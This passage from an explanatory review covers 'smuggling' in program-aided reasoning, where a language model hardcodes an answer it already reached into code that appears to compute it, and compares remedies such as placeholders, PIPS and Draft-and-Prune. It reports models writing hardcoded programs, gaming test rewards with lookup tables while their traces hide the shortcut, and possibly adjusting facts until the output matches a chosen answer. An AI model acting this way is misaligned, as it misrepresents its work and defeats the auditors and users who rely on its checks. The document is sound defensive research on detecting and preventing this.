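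The researchers repeated the test on the specialized systems with simple automatic edits, such as changing a number or swapping a plus for a minus. On the harder sets, the share of Goedel's translations that were provable rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points. Cornish and colleagues think Goedel detected and corrected these cruder errors more easily. Some of the rise may instead come from edits that left a statement true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd".

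The benchmark can't detect a translation that changes the meaning but not the truth value. A system that wrote 0 = 0 for every true step and 0 = 1 for every false one would get a perfect score. The results also describe a system's overall behavior, so they don't settle whether any particular translation is faithful. An auditor can still apply the method to a single question. In Case 177, the auditor could change "Tokyo" to "Paris" in the premise about medals, so that the conclusion no longer follows, and have the model translate the problem again. If the model still produced a proof, the auditor would have much less reason to trust its translation.

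Models also silently correct mistakes people make themselves. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it handled 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. One main cause was a loop that revised each translation until it compiled. Some of the students' errors prevented the statement from compiling, so the loop fixed them, despite a prompt to preserve the student's meaning.

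## Setting the task so that the answer cannot be written in

The tests described so far check for a smuggled answer after the model has written its program. A developer can also change the task beforehand to make writing in the answer harder or impossible. The easiest change is to add a warning to the prompt. The most thorough change researchers have tried is to withhold the question's numbers until the program runs.

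### Warning the model

Amonkar and colleagues wrote two warnings and tried adding each to their usual prompt. Warning A describes the result to avoid, which is code that only outputs an answer the model has already worked out in its trace. Warning B describes the act to avoid, which is putting the question's values into arithmetic before writing any code. Both use a word problem about hourly pay as their example, so neither contains hints about scheduling or logic puzzles.

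The warnings reduced solving from 20% of the average trace to between 14% and 15%. Accuracy didn't change. DeepSeek and Qwen still did some solving in almost every trace where they had done so before, and most of the drop in the number of traces with any solving came from GPT-OSS.

As noted earlier, the warnings almost eliminated GPT-OSS's hardcoded programs on Meeting Planning. The table shows what it wrote in Python instead, for the same 100 problems, leaving out a few steered programs:

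| | No warning | Warning A | Warning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a complete answer | 85 | 60 | 56 |
| Hardcoded programs | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Partly fixed programs | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Independent programs | 42 | 76 | 81 |
| No output | 7 | 7 | 10 |

GPT-OSS still reached a complete answer in more than half of its traces, so in most cases it could have copied the answer but wrote a real program instead. But the number of partly fixed programs rose under warning A. These programs encode the problem, then go through the friends in an order the model had already chosen in its trace. An auditor who looked only for typed-in itineraries would miss these programs and conclude that the warning had solved the problem.

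The wording also matters more on some tasks than on others. On BlocksWorld in Python, warning A reduced the number of hardcoded programs from GPT-OSS from 7 to 1, while warning B reduced it only to 5. These numbers are small, and the model wrote only one program per problem for each prompt, but they are a reason to test a warning on the task where it will be used.

### Giving the model several problems at once

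Amonkar and colleagues also put five problems of the same kind into one prompt and asked for five separate programs. They expected this to discourage the model from solving the problems in its trace, because it could design one encoding for the whole batch but would have to solve each problem by hand.

The models spent 62% fewer tokens per problem on solving, but their reasoning as a whole fell by 61%, so they wrote less of everything. Accuracy dropped by 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 11). The largest losses were on ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell by 15 to 26 points for each model in each language.

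On the two scheduling benchmarks in Python, GPT-OSS did slightly better on batches than on single problems, even with ten problems in a batch. Batching could therefore save money on tasks like these. But it is an imperfect safeguard against smuggling, because every value is still in the prompt and the model can still type in an answer.

### Hiding the values

A placeholder is a name that stands in for one of the question's values. Amonkar and colleagues replaced every person, day, time and duration in a problem with a placeholder, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This example is adapted from one of theirs, with most of the times made up. The ordinary prompt would be:

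```
Find 30 minutes on Monday for Judy and Nicole, between 9:00 and 17:00.
Judy is free all day. Nicole is busy 9:00-11:00 and 12:00-14:00.
```

A model can answer this with a hardcoded program:

```python
print(["Monday", "11:00", "11:30"])
```

With placeholders, the prompt becomes:

```
Find D1 on Day1 for Person1 and Person2, between T3 and T5.
Person1 is free all day. Person2 is busy T3-T2 and T4-T6.
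```

A note in the prompt explains that a dictionary called `VALUES` will contain the real value of each placeholder when the program runs. The numbers in the names are shuffled, so T2 isn't necessarily earlier than T3. A good program might be:

```python
def minutes(name):
    hours, mins = VALUES[name].split(":")
    return int(hours) * 60 + int(mins)

def clock(m):
    return f"{m // 60:02d}:{m % 60:02d}"

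busy = [("T3", "T2"), ("T4", "T6")]
length = VALUES["D1"]
for start in range(minutes("T3"), minutes("T5") - length + 1):
    end = start + length
    if all(end <= minutes(a) or start >= minutes(b) for a, b in busy):
        print([VALUES["Day1"], clock(start), clock(end)])
        break
```

With the original values in the dictionary, the program prints Monday, 11:00 and 11:30. The model couldn't have hardcoded 11:00, because that time wasn't in its input.

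Amonkar and colleagues tested placeholders with Qwen and GPT-OSS on Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning, in both Python and Z3. The average number of solving tokens per trace fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78. On the same problems, the two warnings cut it by only 32% and 18%. With placeholders, the share of traces with any solving fell from 94% to 15%, and 15% is probably an overestimate. A person read ten of the paragraphs that the judge had labeled as solving and found that only four were. The others were mostly about how the program would behave with values the model couldn't see.

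Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but the interval runs from 0.5 points worse to 5.9 better, so there may have been no real change. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, where it went from 66 correct programs to 82. Placeholders fixed 28 problems there, and in 13 of those the original program had taken some or all of its answer from the trace. They must also have broken 12 problems that GPT-OSS had got right before, so hiding the values can make a correct program wrong.

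The main drawback was longer reasoning for one of the models. Qwen's reasoning grew by 54% overall and more than tripled on Calendar Scheduling, while GPT-OSS's shrank by 31%. In the longest of the Qwen traces that the researchers read, the extra text was about making the program robust to cases such as a meeting that ends at 24:00. An ordinary prompt lets a model skip this work, but when the numbers are hidden, it can't rely on a shortcut like the earlier `lcm = 4 * 13`, which works only for some pairs of numbers.

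Placeholders have another advantage for an auditor, who can test the program on changed inputs by supplying a different dictionary.

### What placeholders leave

A model can still write part of the answer into a program without seeing the values. In the example, Person2's meetings are probably listed in order, so a model could guess that the gap between T2 and T4 is free and write a program that always starts the meeting at T2. That program would print the right answer here, but it would be wrong if the gap were shorter than the meeting. On Meeting Planning, a model could write a program that always visits Person2 first. Amonkar and colleagues don't report how many of the programs written with placeholders had part of the answer written in.

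Yes-or-no questions leave another gap. If a question asks whether two people have any free half hour in common, a program can print "yes" without using any values. That answer would be a guess, but it would often be correct.

The method also needs values that can be separated from the structure of the problem, so the researchers left out ZebraLogic and BlocksWorld. In the seating problem, changing Ann, Bob and Cy to Person1, Person2 and Person3 hides nothing useful, because the seating rules are the whole problem. A model could work out that Person1 has chair 1 as easily as it could for Ann.

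A script can insert the placeholders if a benchmark's questions all have the same format. If a customer describes a scheduling problem in an email, a person or another model has to find the values first.

### Making the model write down its facts first

PIPS, the method from Stein and colleagues, is better suited to this messier kind of input. Unlike placeholders, it hides nothing from the model. The full procedure is:

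1. The model rates how likely code is to work on the question, using ten criteria such as how easily it could write the solution as simple code. A small classifier turns the ratings into a choice between code and prose.
2. If the choice is code, the model lists the relevant facts as structured data and writes a function, `solve(symbols)`, that takes the list as its input.
3. The evaluator described earlier runs the function, reviews the facts, the code and the output, and flags any faults.
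4. The model revises the facts, the function or both, and the review runs again. This can go on for up to 30 rounds.

If no version of the program passes the review, PIPS uses the last one, which may be hardcoded. A developer who adopts the method should therefore record which programs never passed.

Although PIPS sharply reduced hardcoding, its effect on accuracy was more modest. In the BIG-Bench Extra Hard tasks that mostly suit code, PIPS fixed a hardcoded answer in 1,138 cases, and accuracy on those cases rose by 5.2 points, or about 59 more correct answers. Fixing a syntax error raised accuracy by 20 points, but in only 200 cases. The larger gain makes sense because a program that can't run is always wrong, while a hardcoded answer is often already right.

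A real program only improves accuracy if the model can write a correct one. Dyck Languages, a task about matching brackets, shows this well:

| Model | Nontrivial programs, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 1.9% to 90.0% | 8.1% to 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.9% to 95.0% | 17.5% to 50.6% |

"Before" is Program of Thoughts and "after" is PIPS. Both models stopped hardcoding, but only GPT-4.1-mini got more answers right. The benefit for Gemini was that its wrong answers now came with code that someone could inspect.

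The choice between code and prose is less reliable than the rest of the method. In about a quarter of all cases, only one of the two would have given the right answer, and for Gemini the switch picked that one 65.3% of the time. The switch can also choose prose too often. On the second set of OmniMath questions, most of which suit code, none of Gemini's answers under PIPS came with a nontrivial program, and its accuracy was identical to that with chain-of-thought. The switch had evidently sent nearly everything to prose, which prevents smuggling but leaves the user with nothing that a computer has checked.

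With Gemini, PIPS cost $0.0023 per question on average, three to four times as much as chain-of-thought or Program of Thoughts.

### How an answer can get into the facts

PIPS can't guarantee a faithful list of facts, partly because the model may reach an answer, right or wrong, before it starts the list. The prompt for the first attempt instructs the model to plan extensively before it writes any facts or code, and the model then writes both in the same reply.

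The model has a clearer opportunity to smuggle in an answer in later rounds. After each run, it receives the program's output and the evaluator's comments, and may revise the facts as well as the code. The evaluator is also supposed to check whether the output looks sensible. So the model can compare the output with the answer it expected and adjust the facts until the two agree.

The earlier picture of simple shapes shows how small a change this would take. The program counts large objects whose x coordinate lies between 0.5 (the brown ball) and 0.7 (the cyan object). The yellow cube is at 0.6 and the blue sphere at 0.4, so the count is 1. If the model had already settled on 2 as its answer, it could change the blue sphere's coordinate from 0.4 to 0.55, and the same code would return 2. The function would still compute the answer from its input, and the new coordinate would look as plausible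 as the old one.

Revising the facts is acceptable in itself, because the first list may contain real mistakes. The prompt tells the model to include only information from the original input, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. GPT-5 sometimes ignored a similar instruction in the Lean experiment described earlier.

A developer could have the model list the facts in a separate request, save the list before any program runs, and have a script report every later change. A person could then compare just the changed facts with the source. Stein and colleagues didn't test this method. Checking only the changes would miss facts that the model had already fitted to an answer in the first list, so a person would also need to check the facts that decide the outcome.

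### Discarding formalizations that don't give one answer

Another approach is to generate many programs and discard the suspicious ones. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for multiple-choice logic questions with exactly one right answer. For each question, a model makes up to 20 independent attempts. In each attempt, it drafts a plan in prose, turns the plan into a program and has up to two rounds to fix any errors that stop the program from running. The solver then tests every option. The method discards programs that support no option (contradictory) or more than one (ambiguous), and takes a majority vote among the rest.

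With 20 attempts by GPT-4, discarding raised accuracy from 45.13% to 78.43% on AR-LSAT, a set of analytical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. It changed almost nothing on three easier benchmarks, where accuracy was already above 98%. Without discarding, going from 10 attempts to 20 raised accuracy on AR-LSAT by less than one point.

These are good results for careless translation. Smuggling is a different matter, because a program built to reach one answer will usually support exactly one option. Suppose a question about the seating problem asks which of these must be true: Ann has chair 1, Bob has chair 3, or Cy has chair 3. The right answer is that Ann has chair 1. These programs would fare as follows:

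| What the program states | What must be true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules | Ann has chair 1 | Kept |
| Only the rule about Ann and Bob | None of the options | Discarded |
| Both rules, and that Bob has chair 3 | Ann has chair 1, Bob has chair 3 | Discarded |
| Only that Cy has chair 3 | Cy has chair 3 | Kept |

The check catches an honest omission and one partly fixed program, but it keeps the last program, which assumes a wrong answer and contains neither rule.

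Discarding could even give smuggled answers more weight in the vote. In a single attempt, only about 43% of GPT-4's programs on AR-LSAT survived. If 2 programs out of 20 assumed an answer, both would survive, along with about 8 of the other 18, and their share of the vote would rise from 10% to 20%. This example is hypothetical, because Ni and colleagues don't report how many of their programs assumed an answer.

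A program that survives the checks can still be wrong. GPT-4 failed on 51 of the 230 questions. For 19 of them, no program survived, so the system gave no answer. For the other 32, about 15% of the questions it answered, it gave a wrong answer supported by at least one program that had passed every check. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't guarantee a correct translation.

The method discards any program that fails the check and doesn't tell the model why, which is worth copying because the model then can't keep adjusting the program until it passes. PIPS does give the model that feedback. Discarding programs means the method needs many attempts. Twenty attempts with GPT-4o used about 125,000 tokens per question, roughly three times as many as a majority vote over 20 chain-of-thought answers.

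Draft-and-Prune may also help newer models less. It raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AR-LSAT from 83.04% with chain-of-thought to 93.83%, but Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.65% with chain-of-thought and 95.43% with Draft-and-Prune. The reason to use a solver with a model like Kimi-K2.5 is to get an extra check on the answer, so smuggling is more of a concern.

### Training the model to show its shortcuts

The remedies so far can be applied to an existing model, but a developer who trains the model can also try to make its shortcuts easier to see. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) studied this with a task in which a small model repairs faulty programs. The prompt contains the faulty code and some tests, and the model earns a reward when its repaired program passes those tests.

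The model can earn the reward without repairing anything, by writing a lookup table. If the program is supposed to add two numbers and the tests use 3 and 5, then 10 and 4, this invented program would pass:

```python
answers = {"3 5": "8", "10 4": "14"}
print(answers[input()])
```

This program is hardcoded with two answers instead of one. It crashes on any other input, so testing it on new data immediately reveals the hardcoding.

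With every training method, the models learned to use lookup tables more often. Their pass rate on the visible tests approached 100%, while their pass rate on hidden tests leveled off at about 32%. The training methods differed in whether the trace revealed the shortcut. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's trace almost never mentioned the table and usually gave what looked like a real analysis of the bug.

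Jia and colleagues tried four changes to the training. They left the reward alone and altered only how the model learned from it, to discourage it from going straight from the prompt to the answer:

- **CoT Gradient** lets only the text of the trace contribute directly to each update of the model's weights.
- **Update Mask** prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the training software calculates the update.
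- **Gradient Mask** leaves that calculation alone but blocks the learning signal along the same path.
- **FACT** disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, so that the model learns to depend on it less.

All of these except Gradient Mask made the lookup table appear in the trace much more often. CoT Gradient gave the most stable results and is more practical than the two masks, which need computing resources that grow with the square of the text's length. The researchers couldn't use either mask with a larger model of 7 billion parameters.

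None of the methods stopped the models from writing lookup tables, so they help an auditor who reads traces but don't improve the programs. The measure of openness was also fairly basic, because a script checked only whether the trace contained lookup code, not whether the model admitted that the code was a shortcut. Seeing the table in the trace is probably enough for an auditor, though.

The same training may not expose smuggling in program-aided reasoning. In the repair task, the model copies expected results from the tests in its prompt, whereas a model that smuggles an answer has usually worked it out itself. Some evidence suggests that the effect carries over to new situations. The researchers trained a model on ordinary math problems with CoT Gradient, then tested it on prompts that suggested a wrong answer. It followed the suggestion about as often as a model with standard training,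 but its trace was much more likely to reflect the suggestion.

Penalizing a model whenever a monitor spots a shortcut in its trace is riskier, because the model can learn to hide its shortcuts rather than stop taking them.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mostly on whether a developer can hide the values that determine the answer. Adding a warning to the prompt takes so little effort that a developer can do it whenever the model writes a program.

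| Type of question | Suitable remedy | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, routes or arithmetic, where the values can be swapped out | Placeholders | Whether the program works on other values, and whether the output passes a validator |
| Logic puzzles and planning, where the rules are the whole problem | A solver or planner that does the searching | Whether dropping a rule or changing the starting position has the expected effect |
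| Pictures or untidy text, with a clear procedure for the answer | A saved list of facts and a function that takes it as input | The facts that decide the answer, and any that changed after a run |
| Logic questions with exactly one right option | Many independent programs, discarding those that don't support exactly one option | Whether the surviving programs contain all the premises and don't assume the answer |
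| Proofs from premises stated in English | Translation in one request and proof in another, with the axioms locked | The translation itself, and whether the proof needs each premise |
| Yes-or-no questions that rest on one recalled fact | A program that states the fact as a premise | The fact, against an outside source |
| Judgments with no procedure, such as the mood of a letter | An answer in prose, presented as the model's judgment | The judgment, by reading the letter |
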